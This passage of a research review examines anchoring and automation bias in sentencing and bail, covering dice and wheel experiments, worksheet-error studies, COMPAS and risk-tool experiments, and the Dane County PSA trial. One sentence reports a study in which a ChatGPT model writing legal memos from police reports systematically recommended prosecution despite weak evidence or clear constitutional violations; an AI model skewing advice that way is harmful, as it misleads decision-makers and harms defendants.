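Anchoring can occur even when the number is obviously irrelevant. In the best-known demonstration, from 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then gave their own estimate. According to The Law Project's *The Anchoring Bias and its Effect on Judges*, the estimates averaged 25 in the group that saw 10 and 45 in the group that saw 65.

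The anchoring index expresses this pull as a percentage:

anchoring index = (difference between the mean judgements) ÷ (difference between the anchors)

For the wheel, the index is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or about 36 percent. An index of zero would mean the anchors had no effect, and 100 percent would mean the estimates moved as far as the anchors did.

### Why anchors work

Tversky and Kahneman's own explanation was insufficient adjustment. People start at the anchor, move towards a more sensible answer, and stop too early. For example, a judge might accept anything from 12 to 20 months for a burglary. She would stop at 20 if she were adjusting down from a prosecutor's request for 30 months, but at 12 if she were adjusting up from a request for 6.

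The adjustment theory works well when people supply their own starting point. Someone guessing the freezing point of vodka may start from that of water, know it is too high, and not go low enough. But if the prosecutor asks for a plausible sentence, such as 15 months, the judge has no reason to adjust, so the theory has trouble explaining why plausible anchors also have an effect. Englich (2006) makes this objection in *Blind or Biased?*, a review of courtroom anchoring, and prefers an explanation based on selective recall.

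On that account, the judge considers whether 30 months might be right and looks for facts that would support it, such as the burglar's record or the frightened householder. She may decide that 30 is too much, but those facts are still on her mind when she chooses her own sentence. Even a ridiculous anchor can have this effect. *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, 2015) describes an experiment in which students were first asked whether the average textbook cost more or less than $7,163.52. No textbook costs that much, but the question presumably brings expensive ones to mind, and the students' estimates went up.

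*Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) provides direct evidence for selective recall in sentencing. Incriminating arguments came to mind more easily after a high sentencing demand than after a low one.

According to a newer theory, anchors change how people use a scale but not what they believe. Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon found that people gave a lower estimate of a giraffe's weight in pounds if they had just estimated a raccoon's weight. Estimating the raccoon's weight first did not affect their estimates of the giraffe's height or its weight in grand pianos, so they were picturing the same giraffe and only using the scale of pounds differently.

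Which theory is right matters for courts because a risk score and a ruling usually have different units. If anchors only distort a scale, a score of 5 out of 6 should have little effect on a sentence in months, while a recommendation of 30 months could have a large one. If anchors work through selective recall, a score of 5 could also lengthen the sentence by drawing the judge's attention to the worst parts of the file. Most of the legal experiments use the same unit for the anchor and the answer, so they are better evidence about recommended sentences and bail amounts than about risk scores.

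### The dice experiment

The most famous of these experiments is in *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences*. Participants read about a woman caught stealing from a supermarket for the twelfth time, along with the relevant passages of the German penal code. They rolled dice to determine the prosecutor's demand, in months, and wrote the result on their questionnaire. The dice were loaded and always gave 3 or 9. Participants then said whether the demand was too low, too high or just right, and chose a sentence.

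Kahneman gives the averages as 8 months for those who rolled a 9 and 5 months for those who rolled a 3. The anchoring index is therefore (8 − 5) ÷ (9 − 3), or 50 percent. Both averages are rounded to whole months, so the exact index could be from 33 to 67 percent.

Kahneman describes the participants as judges with an average of more than fifteen years on the bench. Englich, who ran the study, describes them as junior lawyers with some first experience of criminal cases. Her account is the one to trust, so none of the people who rolled the dice were sitting judges. 79 percent said the demand was irrelevant to their decision. The rest may have thought it mattered, even though they had set it by rolling the dice themselves.

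An earlier experiment in the same paper tested 39 practising judges and prosecutors with an average of thirteen years' experience. They read the same case and saw the same demands of 3 or 9 months, but this time the instructions told them that the number was random. The average sentences were about 4 and 6 months respectively, according to The Decision Lab's *Does Anchoring Work In The Courtroom?*. Englich concedes that some participants may not have believed the instructions, so the team then used dice to make the randomness more obvious, but that experiment had the least experienced participants.

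The "fifteen years" may come from another experiment by the same group, which Mussweiler, Englich and Strack summarise in *Anchoring effect*. Its participants were trial judges with that much experience, and the sentencing demand came from a computer science student in the role of prosecutor. Judges who considered a demand of 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than those who considered a demand of 12.

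| Source of the anchor | Participants | Anchors | Mean judgements | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel of fortune | Volunteers | 10 and 65 percent | 25 and 45 percent | 36% |
| Demand described as random | Judges and prosecutors | 3 and 9 months | About 4 and 6 months | 33% |
| Demand set by dice | Junior lawyers | 3 and 9 months | 5 and 8 months | 50% |
| Demand from a student | Trial judges | 12 and 34 months | Almost 8 months apart | About 36% |

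The German experiments were too small for the differences between these rows to mean much. The dice study had 52 participants, and the three studies in the paper that introduced the student prosecutor had between 16 and 44 each. In the study of 39 judges and prosecutors, the confidence interval for the effect only just excludes zero.

Englich reports that experienced judges were as susceptible to anchoring as junior lawyers but felt much more certain of their sentences. She also describes more realistic experiments, including one in which a spectator heckles the court with "Give him five years in jail!" or "Set him free!". The results were less uniform than she suggests. A later meta-analysis includes two comparisons from the heckling study, one with a large effect (*d* = 0.92) and one with hardly any (*d* = 0.16).

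### Experiments on American judges

The legal scholars Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich (who was also a federal magistrate judge) have tested judges in larger numbers. *Invisible Judgments* (Dominguez Braswell, 2026) reports that their first study involved 167 federal magistrate judges. In the anchoring experiment, judges decided how much to award an injured plaintiff. Some first had to rule on a meritless motion to dismiss, in which the defendant argued that the case was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court to hear this kind of dispute. The Law Project reports that these judges awarded about 29 percent less than those who did not rule on the motion.

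The same team found that judges' awards also moved towards a figure in inadmissible evidence, which the judges had to disregard. This is a stricter test than the $75,000 motion. A judge who rejects a motion may still suspect that the defendant had some reason to think the claim was small, but the law forbids any use of inadmissible evidence.

Rachlinski and colleagues later ran four studies with more than 600 trial judges in three countries. Telling judges about a legal cap on damages raised their awards, although a cap is supposed to stop large awards and has no obvious bearing on what a smaller injury is worth. A plaintiff's mention of an award on a television court show also affected how much judges awarded. Judges gave shorter sentences when they had to state them in months instead of years, and the order in which they saw two criminal cases changed the sentences in both.

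The months-and-years result fits scale distortion better than it fits selective recall. Nobody suggested a sentence to these judges, and the facts of the crime were the same in either unit. The result also means that a court form can influence sentences just by having a box marked "months".

All these cases were hypothetical, so the judges may have been less careful than they would be in court. On the other hand, none of the experiments put them under the pressure of a full docket.

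### What the studies show together

Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021) combined 29 studies with 8,549 participants, about a quarter of them legal professionals, in their meta-analysis *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*. They analysed two study designs separately. In studies that compared people who saw an anchor with people who saw none, the average effect was *d* = 0.58. In studies that compared a high anchor with a low one, it was *d* = 0.91. A larger effect is expected in the second design because the two anchors shift judgements in opposite directions.

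Those figures are probably too high because of publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour studies that find an effect. A standard correction added 14 estimated missing results to each group, which reduced the effects to 0.40 and 0.62. The correction is only a rough guide because it works badly when the true effect varies between studies, as it surely does here. In the first design, ten unpublished results had a larger average effect than the published ones (0.73 against 0.54), the opposite of what publication bias would produce, though the difference could easily be chance.

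Bystranowski and colleagues also looked for conditions that make anchoring stronger or weaker:

- **Legal training.** Professionals were slightly less susceptible than laypeople in both designs (0.49 against 0.64, and 0.84 against 0.94). Neither difference was statistically significant, and the "professionals" included 244 law students.
- **Extreme anchors.** Moderate anchors had the largest effects, which suggests that an absurd demand loses some of its force. The differences were again uncertain.
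- **Asking for a comparison.** Some studies asked participants whether the right answer was above or below the anchor, while others only showed it to them. The effect was the same in the first design and somewhat larger with the question in the second.

Outside the law, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, found a large average anchoring effect that remained after a correction for publication bias. The effect was weak or absent when people happened to see a number but had no reason to compare anything with it. This matters for courts that require judges to state whether they agree with a recommendation, since that requirement amounts to asking for a comparison.

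Direct replications would be more convincing than another average of existing studies, and Bystranowski and colleagues call for them. The experiments on judges repeat the basic finding with different cases and anchors, but most come from the German group or the American one. In one other experiment, an irrelevant anchor affected laypeople and law students but not legal practitioners. Anchoring probably affects judges too, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and the 50 percent figure from the dice study is not a good guide to what happens in court.

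### When a judge should move towards a number

A judge who moves towards a number may just be learning from it. Suppose she thinks a defendant has a 30 percent chance of missing court, and an equally reliable source says 50 percent. If she has no reason to prefer either estimate, she should settle on 40 percent, and that ten-point change would not be evidence of bias.

How far she should move depends on how reliable the two estimates are. If their errors are unrelated, the best combination weights each estimate by one over the square of its typical error. If her estimates are typically off by 20 points and the tool's by 10, the tool's estimate should get four times the weight of hers, and she should move to (30 + 4 × 50) ÷ 5, or 46 percent. If the error sizes were reversed, she should move only to 34 percent. If she had already given proper weight to every fact that goes into the score, she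 should stay at 30, because the score would add no new information.

In practice nobody knows a judge's typical error, so nobody can say whether a move from 30 to 40 percent was too large. Experiments with dice and inadmissible evidence are useful because neither should affect the judgement, so any consistent movement is a mistake.

Prosecutors' and plaintiffs' demands are harder to interpret because they may contain information, since a plaintiff who asks for more may have suffered more. Bystranowski and colleagues describe an experiment that tried to separate anchoring from this kind of inference by also asking participants how serious the harm was. Higher demands led to higher awards but did not make the injury seem any worse, so it is hard to explain the higher awards by what participants learned about the injury from the demand.

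If numbers affected judgements only by giving people information, irrelevant ones would have no effect. Across the studies that compared an anchor with none, irrelevant anchors had an average effect of 0.52 and relevant ones 0.59. The difference is small, but the studies also differed in their cases and in how extreme the anchors were. Glöckner and Englich avoided this problem by varying relevance within the same experiments, but their results conflict. Relevant anchors had about twice the effect of irrelevant ones in one experiment, and slightly less effect than irrelevant ones in another. With only 30 to 44 people in each comparison, these experiments are weak evidence about whether relevance matters.

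### Mistakes on sentencing worksheets

The best evidence from actual courts comes from arithmetic errors in sentence recommendations. *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion* (Bushway, Owens and Piehl, 2012) studied Maryland, where advisory guidelines recommend a sentence but judges can depart from it. A worksheet turns facts about the offence and the offender into the recommendation. About one worksheet in ten contained a calculation error, so the judge saw a recommendation that the guidelines did not support.

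It is ordinarily very difficult to measure the influence of a recommendation, because serious crimes get high recommendations and would get long sentences even if judges ignored the worksheets. Errors in the worksheets let Bushway and his co-authors separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the crime, since they could work out the correct recommendation and compare it with the one the judge received. Suppose two defendants' worksheets record the same facts and should both recommend 24 months, but one shows 34 because of an addition error. If defendants with the higher number consistently receive longer sentences, the crime can't be the reason.

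For drug offences, the recommendation's own effect on sentences was roughly half as large as the overall link between the two. Suppose that sentences rise by eight months for every ten that the guidelines add. About four of those eight months would come from the number itself, and the other four from features of the case that raise both the recommendation and the judge's own view of its seriousness. An arithmetic error on the worksheet that added ten months to the recommendation would therefore add about four months to the defendant's time in prison.

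The results differed for other offences. In violent cases, recommendations that were too high had a similar effect, but judges responded more strongly to ones that were too low. For property offences there was no evidence of an effect. Bushway and his co-authors suggest that judges see so many property cases that they don't need the worksheet. This is plausible, but it seems to conflict with the German finding that experience gives no protection. Perhaps experience with a particular kind of case helps, but years on the bench in general do not.

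The design depends on the worksheet errors being unrelated to anything else that affects the sentence. If the people who fill in the worksheets tend to err toward the sentence they expect, the errors would partly reflect real features of the case, and the estimated effect would be too large.

Even a perfect version of this study would not establish the judges' reasons. A judge who trusts a worksheet doesn't know that it contains an error, and following official guidelines is often reasonable. The drug cases show that the recommended number changes sentences, which is what a court considering a tool most needs to know. They can't show how much of the change is anchoring and how much is ordinary deference to the guidelines. The dice experiment avoids this problem because nobody defers to dice, but it involved no real sentences.

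### The anchors judges already have

Judges who don't use an algorithmic tool also hear numbers before they rule. Ebbesen and Konečni observed bail hearings in San Diego in the 1970s and found that the prosecutor's request was one of the main influences on the bail amount. Englich cites a later study in which bail decisions depended on whether the prosecution opposed bail or asked for conditions, and two later analyses of court files in which judges gave heavy weight to the prosecution's requests.

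These field studies can't separate anchoring from learning, because prosecutors ask for more in worse cases. But the experiments with random demands suggest that at least some of the influence is anchoring. In German trials the prosecutor also demands a sentence before the defence recommends one. Englich and her colleagues found that defence lawyers moved their recommendations towards the prosecutor's demand, apparently without noticing, so the prosecutor influences both numbers the judge hears. Englich suggests letting the defence speak first.

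A hearing with a score or a recommendation should therefore be compared with one in which the judge hears the prosecutor's number, not one without any number. Unlike a prosecutor, a tool has no stake in winning the case, and researchers can measure its accuracy, which they can't do for most bail requests. But these advantages don't guarantee that it would weaken the prosecutor's influence. In the studies that Bystranowski and colleagues combined, the main anchor's effect was smaller when there was a second, competing number in one design (0.40 instead of 0.63) and larger in the other (1.18 instead of 0.84).

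## Laboratory experiments on following algorithmic scores

A risk score is harder to dismiss than a roll of dice or a prosecutor's demand. Some researchers expect people to trust such scores too much and others expect too little trust, a disagreement that matters most when the score is wrong.

### What a judge might do with a wrong score

Automation bias takes two forms, errors of commission and errors of omission. A judge makes an error of commission when she follows a score despite evidence that it is wrong. For example, a clerk might enter the same missed hearing twice, giving a defendant a score of 5 out of 6 instead of 3, and the judge might detain him because of the 5 even though the file shows he missed only one hearing. A judge makes an error of omission when she overlooks a problem because the tool didn't flag it. For example, she might see that a defendant has no violence flag,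 skim the police report, and miss a threat he made to a witness.

The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explain automation bias in terms of attention in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They link it to complacency, the failure to check an automated system often enough, which earlier researchers had usually treated as a separate problem. Complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. A judge at a busy arraignment session has to read, listen and rule, while the score is already calculated. Checking the facts behind the score is the easiest task to skip, especially if earlier checks found no errors.

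According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians are least likely to catch a decision aid's errors when the aid has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once, and when they are at the end of a shift. If the end of a shift affects judges in the same way, a tired judge might rely more on an algorithmic score even if tiredness alone hardly changes her rulings.

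*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 20 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists also did worse with wrong suggestions, falling from 82 to 46 percent. These results include no figure for radiologists working without suggestions, so the gaps combine the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones.

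*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a similar effect in pathology. Participants' judgements shifted towards the AI's predictions whether or not the system was accurate, and shifted more under time pressure. More experienced participants relied on the AI less, so they may also have neglected good advice.

People who are confident in their own decisions may be less prone to automation bias. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article on patient safety, cites a 2012 review of clinical decision support by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt and two older studies for this finding. Experienced judges are confident, but Englich found that they were just as susceptible to anchoring as junior lawyers. A confident judge may therefore decline to defer to a number and still be influenced by it.

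The opposite worry is algorithm aversion, a term Dietvorst and colleagues introduced after finding that people who had watched a statistical model make mistakes became reluctant to use it, even if it had outperformed a human. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) describes it as a lower tolerance for errors by algorithms than by people. The evidence conflicts. Logg and colleagues found "algorithm appreciation", in which people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm, while *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019) cites an experiment in which supposedly statistical advice had much less influence than supposedly human advice.

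For the defendant with the mistaken 5, automation bias predicts that the judge will follow the score, particularly if she is busy. Algorithm appreciation predicts that she will give it more weight than she would give the same wrong estimate from a probation officer. Algorithm aversion matters only if she notices the mistake, in which case she may rule correctly and then ignore accurate scores in the next twenty cases. One judge could show all three tendencies over a year, so a single experiment is unlikely to settle which theory is right.

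### Real scores and altered scores

Vaccaro and Waldo tested how COMPAS scores influenced 225 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The participants read 40 short profiles of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, which listed each defendant's age, sex, race, charge and criminal history. They gave each defendant a risk score and predicted whether the person would commit another crime within two years. A third of the participants saw only the profiles, a third also saw the real COMPAS scores, and a third saw the profiles and scores with a warning that COMPAS might overrate the risk of minority offenders.

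The scores did not make participants more accurate. Participants were right 54.2 percent of the time without the scores, 51.0 percent with them, and 53.5 percent with both the scores and the warning. None of these differences was statistically significant. COMPAS alone was right 65 percent of the time, so participants would have been more accurate if they had copied its predictions.

In a second experiment, one group saw every COMPAS score lowered by three points and another saw every score raised by three, with the results kept between 0 and 10. The first group scored the defendants 3.88 on average and the second 5.96. Vaccaro and Waldo report an anchoring index of 57 percent, which looks too high. If the original scores were spread evenly from 1 to 10, the two altered scores would be about five points apart on average. Dividing the 2.08-point difference between the groups by that gap gives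 an index of about 41 percent, which is still a large effect.

The two results are compatible because one concerns the accuracy of predictions and the other concerns how far ratings move toward the score. Suppose a participant would give a defendant a 5 on her own and always moves 40 percent of the way to the score she sees. A real score of 6 takes her to 5.4, which probably won't change her yes-or-no prediction. When a real score does change her prediction, it may correct a mistake or create one, and over 40 defendants these effects can cancel out. Altered scores of 3 and 9 would take her to 4.2 and 6.6. Each alteration also pushes every defendant's rating in the same direction, so the changes add up. The first experiment therefore shows only that using COMPAS did not improve people's predictions, not that they ignored it.

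Some of the movement may have been reasonable learning, since participants could not have known that the scores were altered, but the effect on the defendant is the same either way.

Tools can err in one direction, as Static-99's overestimate of reoffending shows. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, researchers asked a ChatGPT model to write more than 140,000 legal memos from real police reports and found that it systematically recommended prosecution, even when the evidence was minimal or the reports showed clear constitutional violations. The experiment included no human prosecutors, so it does not show whether they would follow such memos.

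### How far people move towards a score

Green and Chen directly measured how much a risk tool moved people's estimates. They built the tool from data on 47,141 felony defendants whom courts had released before trial. It predicted about as well as the tools in use, with an AUC of 0.67. They then asked 554 people on Mechanical Turk to estimate, in steps of 10 percentage points, how likely each of 25 defendants was to miss court or be arrested before trial. Only some participants saw the tool's estimate.

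The researchers scored each answer with this formula, where the outcome is 1 if the defendant missed court or was arrested and 0 otherwise:

reward = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

Someone who answers 30 percent gets 0.91 if nothing goes wrong and 0.51 if something does.

| | Average reward | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People without the tool | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People with the tool | 0.786 | 14.8% |
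| The tool alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

The tool helped, but people who used it still did worse than the tool alone. Answering 50 percent every time earns exactly 0.75, barely less than people earned without the tool. About 30 percent of the defendants in the full dataset missed court or were arrested. If the same was true of those in the experiment, answering 30 percent every time would have earned about 0.79, slightly more than people earned with the tool. Much of the tool's benefit may have come from correcting people's overestimates of how often defendants miss court or are arrested. When the tool's estimate was lower than the unaided group's, the difference averaged 25 percentage points, compared with 11 when it was higher.

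To calculate the tool's influence, Green and Chen used a group version of weight on advice, the share of the distance between a person's own estimate and the advice that the final estimate moves:

influence = (average with the tool − average without it) ÷ (tool's estimate − average without it)

Suppose people without the tool put a defendant's risk at 50 percent on average, the tool estimates 30 percent, and people who see its estimate say 38 percent. Their answer has moved 12 of the 20 percentage points toward the tool's estimate, an influence of 0.6. The average influence in the experiment was 0.61.

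Participants would have predicted more accurately if they had followed the tool more closely. It used the same facts that they had, apart from the defendant's race and sex, and predicted better, so most people should have followed it almost completely. The few who said they did earned the highest rewards. But Vaccaro and Waldo's participants also moved a long way towards scores that were deliberately wrong. People can rely too little on good scores and too much on bad ones because they can't tell them apart. Green and Chen found that participants' ratings of the tool's accuracy were not significantly related to how accurate it had been on the 25 defendants they assessed. Participants who were more confident in their own predictions tended to do worse.

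The tool's influence also depended on the defendant's race. When its estimate was lower than the unaided group's, its influence was nearly the same for black and white defendants. When its estimate was higher, its influence was 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white ones. But the tool raised estimates by an average of 7.5 percentage points for black defendants and 6.3 for white ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

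Participants also departed from the tool differently by race, giving a higher estimate than the tool's for 30 percent of black defendants and 22 percent of white ones. Green and Chen found no significant effect of race after accounting for defendants' records. Participants tended to raise their estimates for people with more previous arrests and convictions, which black defendants had more of on average. The tool had already counted these facts, so participants were counting them twice. A judge who sees a high score and raises it further because of the defendant's long record would make the same mistake.

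### Why only 7.6 percent of predictions changed

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues seem to have found much less influence. They asked 103 Americans, most of whom had served on a jury, to predict whether each of 50 Broward County defendants would commit a crime within two years. After each answer, participants saw the prediction of a program similar to COMPAS, were told that it was right 68 percent of the time, and could change their own prediction. They changed 7.6 percent of their predictions (390 of 5,150), and their accuracy rose from 60.2 to 61.6 percent.

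The 7.6 percent figure understates the effect of the advice. Participants already agreed with the program in 72 percent of cases, so they usually had nothing to change. They reversed 340 of the 1,458 predictions that conflicted with the advice, or 23 percent. A yes-or-no answer also hides smaller changes. Someone who goes from 80 to 55 percent sure that a defendant will reoffend still answers yes, but Green and Chen's scale would have registered the change. Participants did report less confidence when the program's prediction differed from theirs.

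The experiment's participants may have been so much harder to sway than the radiologists because they had already committed to an answer and knew that the program was wrong about a third of the time. According to research cited by PSQH, people are less likely to question automation they believe to be right at least 70 percent of the time. This program fell just short of that, whereas the radiologists had seen ten correct suggestions in a row.

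In the experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants who initially disagreed with the program were persuaded more by harsh advice, which predicted a new crime, than by lenient advice, which predicted none. Seeing the advice reduced disagreement with harsh predictions by 26 percent and with lenient ones by 18 percent. The researchers conclude instead that lenient advice had a stronger effect, perhaps because of the presumption of innocence. But before seeing the advice, participants disagreed with lenient predictions 1,149 times and with harsh ones only 309 times, so far more answers could move in the lenient direction.

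In a second study, participants learned after each case whether the defendant had reoffended. This feedback did not make them follow the program more. It also made no difference whether the program was mostly right or mostly wrong in the early cases, although algorithm aversion should make people less willing to follow a program after seeing it make mistakes. But each group had only 20 people, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. In a third study, paying participants for correct predictions did not make them more responsive to the advice, but paying them to follow it did.

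In these experiments, people moved their predictions an average of 61 percent of the way to the tool's estimate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise the effect of algorithmic advice on predictions as modest, which is fair as a description of accuracy but understates the tool's influence.

### An experiment with 340 judges

Hardly any of this evidence comes from judges. The most important exception is Skeem, Scurich and Monahan's *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants* (2020). They recruited 340 judges with criminal sentencing experience and randomly assigned each to one of four versions of a case. The defendant had a drug conviction, and the judge could choose probation, jail or prison.

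The versions differed in only two ways. The defendant was either a casual construction labourer who had dropped out of high school or a computer technician with a degree, and the judge either received risk assessment information about him or did not. That information was the same for both men and put their risk at moderate to high. The case was deliberately borderline, so that either probation or incarceration would be a reasonable sentence.

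Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, a summary that quotes the paper at length, gives these probabilities of a sentence to jail or prison:

| | Without risk information | With risk information | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer defendant | 45.8% | 61.2% | +15.4 points |
| More affluent defendant | 59.5% | 44.4% | −15.1 points |

The judges were more lenient towards the poorer man when they did not have the risk information, but more lenient towards the richer man when they did. The result held when the researchers controlled for the judges' sex, race, politics and jurisdiction.

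The risk information had a substantial effect on both defendants, but in opposite directions, so the average of the two rows is about 53 percent in both columns. A researcher who compared only the overall incarceration rates with and without the information would have concluded that judges ignored it. Any study of a real court that reports only an overall rate could have the same problem.

Skeem and colleagues explain the reversal by noting that judges have to weigh both blame and risk at sentencing. Poverty can make an offender seem less to blame for a past crime, because he had fewer chances in life, but more likely to commit another. Without a score, judges may have been thinking mainly about blame. The risk information then drew their attention to the future, and the same facts about the man's education and work began to count against him. Judges may also have found the same score more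 alarming for a labourer than for a technician.

Simple versions of automation bias and anchoring both predict that the same information would push both sentences in the same direction, so neither fits this result. It is closer to the selective-recall theory of anchoring, in which a number changes which facts in the file come to mind. It also resembles the double counting in Green and Chen's experiment. Some risk tools already include education, so a judge who treats a high school dropout as riskier than his score implies may be counting education twice.

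The explanation is plausible but tentative. The researchers did not predict the result, as they had expected the defendant's wealth to affect sentences in the same way with and without risk information. The estimates are also imprecise. If the four groups were about the same size, each had around 85 judges, and a rough calculation gives a margin of error of about 15 percentage points for each of the two changes. The gap between the defendants went from 13.7 points in one direction to 16.8 in the other, a swing of 30.5 points with a margin of error of about 21. The swing is therefore unlikely to be pure chance, but its true size could be anywhere from about 10 to 50 points.

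Skeem and colleagues caution that their finding may not generalize. Borderline cases leave the most room for irrelevant considerations, people may associate drug crime with poverty more than they do other offences, and it is unknown whether a low score would have the same effect. They also expect the effect to be weaker in a real courtroom, where the judge has a fuller file and sees the defendant in person. The experiment shows that giving every judge the same information need not make them treat defendants more alike, but it doesn't show that the information made sentencing worse, because it can't establish which sentences were right.

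### Following advice that fits a stereotype

Selective adherence, unlike automation bias, means following advice when it fits one's existing beliefs or stereotypes and ignoring it otherwise. A judge who distrusts poor defendants might accept a high score for a labourer without question and look for reasons to reject the same score for a technician.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested both ideas in three experiments in the Netherlands. They did not find that people deferred more to an algorithm than to a human expert who gave the same advice. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the group to which the person being assessed belonged, whether the advice came from a human or an algorithm. This pattern did not appear when the third experiment repeated the test with civil servants. The researchers suspect that officials had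 become more alert to discrimination after a recent scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results to decide who might be cheating on childcare benefits.

If that explanation is right, selective adherence depends on what officials have recently learned to worry about, and training might reduce it. But the explanation is a guess made after seeing the data, and civil servants may just differ from the general public. Skeem and colleagues' study of judges is better evidence that professionals let stereotypes affect how they use a score, although nobody measured which scores the judges accepted or rejected.

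### From the laboratory to the courtroom

Most of the participants who predicted reoffending had no legal training. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that judges differ in their experience with risk tools and in local attitudes to jail, which could distort a comparison. But random assignment balances such differences among judges as well as it does among laypeople, and Skeem and colleagues used it successfully. The stronger argument for lay participants is that they are easier to recruit in large numbers. Anchoring experiments suggest that legal training reduces the effect only slightly, if at all, so laypeople may be a tolerable guide to how much a score influences a judge, though they are a poor guide to how accurate the judge would be.

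The short vignettes are a more serious problem. In the two American prediction experiments and the German one, participants had the recorded facts but hardly any of what Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call *U*, the relevant facts that only a judge observes. Following the tool was therefore bound to be a good strategy, and nobody had a good reason to override it. The vignettes also left out the police reports, victim statements and other material of uneven relevance that fill a real file.

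Short vignettes also make the score more prominent. In an experiment by McPhee, Heilbrun and colleagues on how judges and probation officers use juvenile risk ratings, the first part of the case gave little more than a boy's age, race, offence and risk category, and the fact that it was his first arrest. The rating would be easier to overlook in a thick file, although a judge with only three minutes to read the file might go straight to the rating.

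Accountability could make judges rely on the score either more or less than participants do. A participant loses at most a small bonus for a wrong prediction, whereas a judge may face a newspaper story or a difficult election if someone she released commits a violent crime. That risk might make her check the score more carefully, but it might also make her follow a high score to protect herself, since she is hard to blame for detaining a person whom the official tool rated dangerous. The third study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues makes the second possibility more worrying, because only a reward for following the advice made people follow it more.

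Judges also use the same tool for years, while most experiments last less than an hour. The radiologists' experience suggests that a run of correct advice builds trust, and a tool that is usually right would give judges many such runs. But judges can see only some of the tool's mistakes. A judge may well hear about it when a defendant with a low score commits a crime after release, but nobody can find out whether a detained defendant with a high score would have stayed out of trouble. Over time, she could come to distrust low scores while still trusting high ones, even if the tool makes both kinds of mistake equally often. An experiment that tells participants the true outcome of every case can't reproduce this effect.

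Finally, the participants worked alone. Judges in the same courthouse talk to each other, work with the same prosecutors and inherit local habits about bail, so one judge's attitude to a tool can spread to her colleagues. If a respected judge calls the scores useless, others may stop looking at them. Experiments that keep participants apart can't detect this influence.

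## What judges and agencies do with scores in practice

The first randomised trial of a risk score in a working criminal court took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. It tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) together with the county's rule for recommending a signature bond or cash bail. The judge made real decisions and had police reports and lawyers' arguments to consider as well as the score.

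### The Dane County trial

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, staff in the clerk's office calculated the PSA for every case. They gave the judge a printout with the scores, the recommendation, and the defendant's age and criminal history only if the case number ended in an even digit. A clerk assigned the numbers in order as cases arrived, and nobody else knew which number was next, so prosecutors couldn't steer a defendant into one group. Imai and colleagues report that defendants in the two groups had similar recorded backgrounds.

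The hearings otherwise went ahead as usual. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and the lawyers sometimes added details about the defendant's job, family or record. Most of the laboratory studies left out this kind of information.

According to Harvard Gazette's *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), a single judge held all the hearings in the analysis. Because the same judge decided cases with and without the printout, differences between judges can't explain the results. But the most rigorous study in this field therefore covers only one judge's decisions.

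The published analyses use interim data on 1,891 people, about 40 percent of the cases in the trial. The data cover each person's first hearing and any later missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes. The judge gave a signature bond to 705 of the 943 defendants without a PSA printout and to 705 of the 948 with one, about 75 percent of each group. Although the rates are nearly identical, comparing the judge's decisions with the individual PSA recommendations suggests that the judge did not ignore the PSA.

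### Agreement is not deference

Staff calculated the PSA for both groups, so it is possible to check how often the judge matched recommendations that the judge never saw. The figures come from Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, with the totals added here:

| | Judge had no printout | Judge had the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
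| Both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Judge more lenient than the recommendation | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge harsher than the recommendation | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| **Total agreement** | **69.9%** | **75.5%** |

The judge's decisions matched about three-quarters of the PSA's recommendations when the judge saw the printout, and 70 percent when the judge did not. The high rate of agreement therefore doesn't show that the judge usually followed the tool. The judge and the PSA both take account of criminal records, so they will often reach the same answer independently.

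Some of the agreement between the judge and the county's rule would occur by chance. In the group without printouts, the judge chose a signature bond in 74.8 percent of cases, and the rule recommended one in 63.5 percent. If the judge's choices and the rule's recommendations had been unrelated, they would still have agreed on a signature bond in 47.5 percent of cases (0.748 × 0.635) and on cash bail in 9.2 percent (0.252 × 0.365), or about 57 percent in total.

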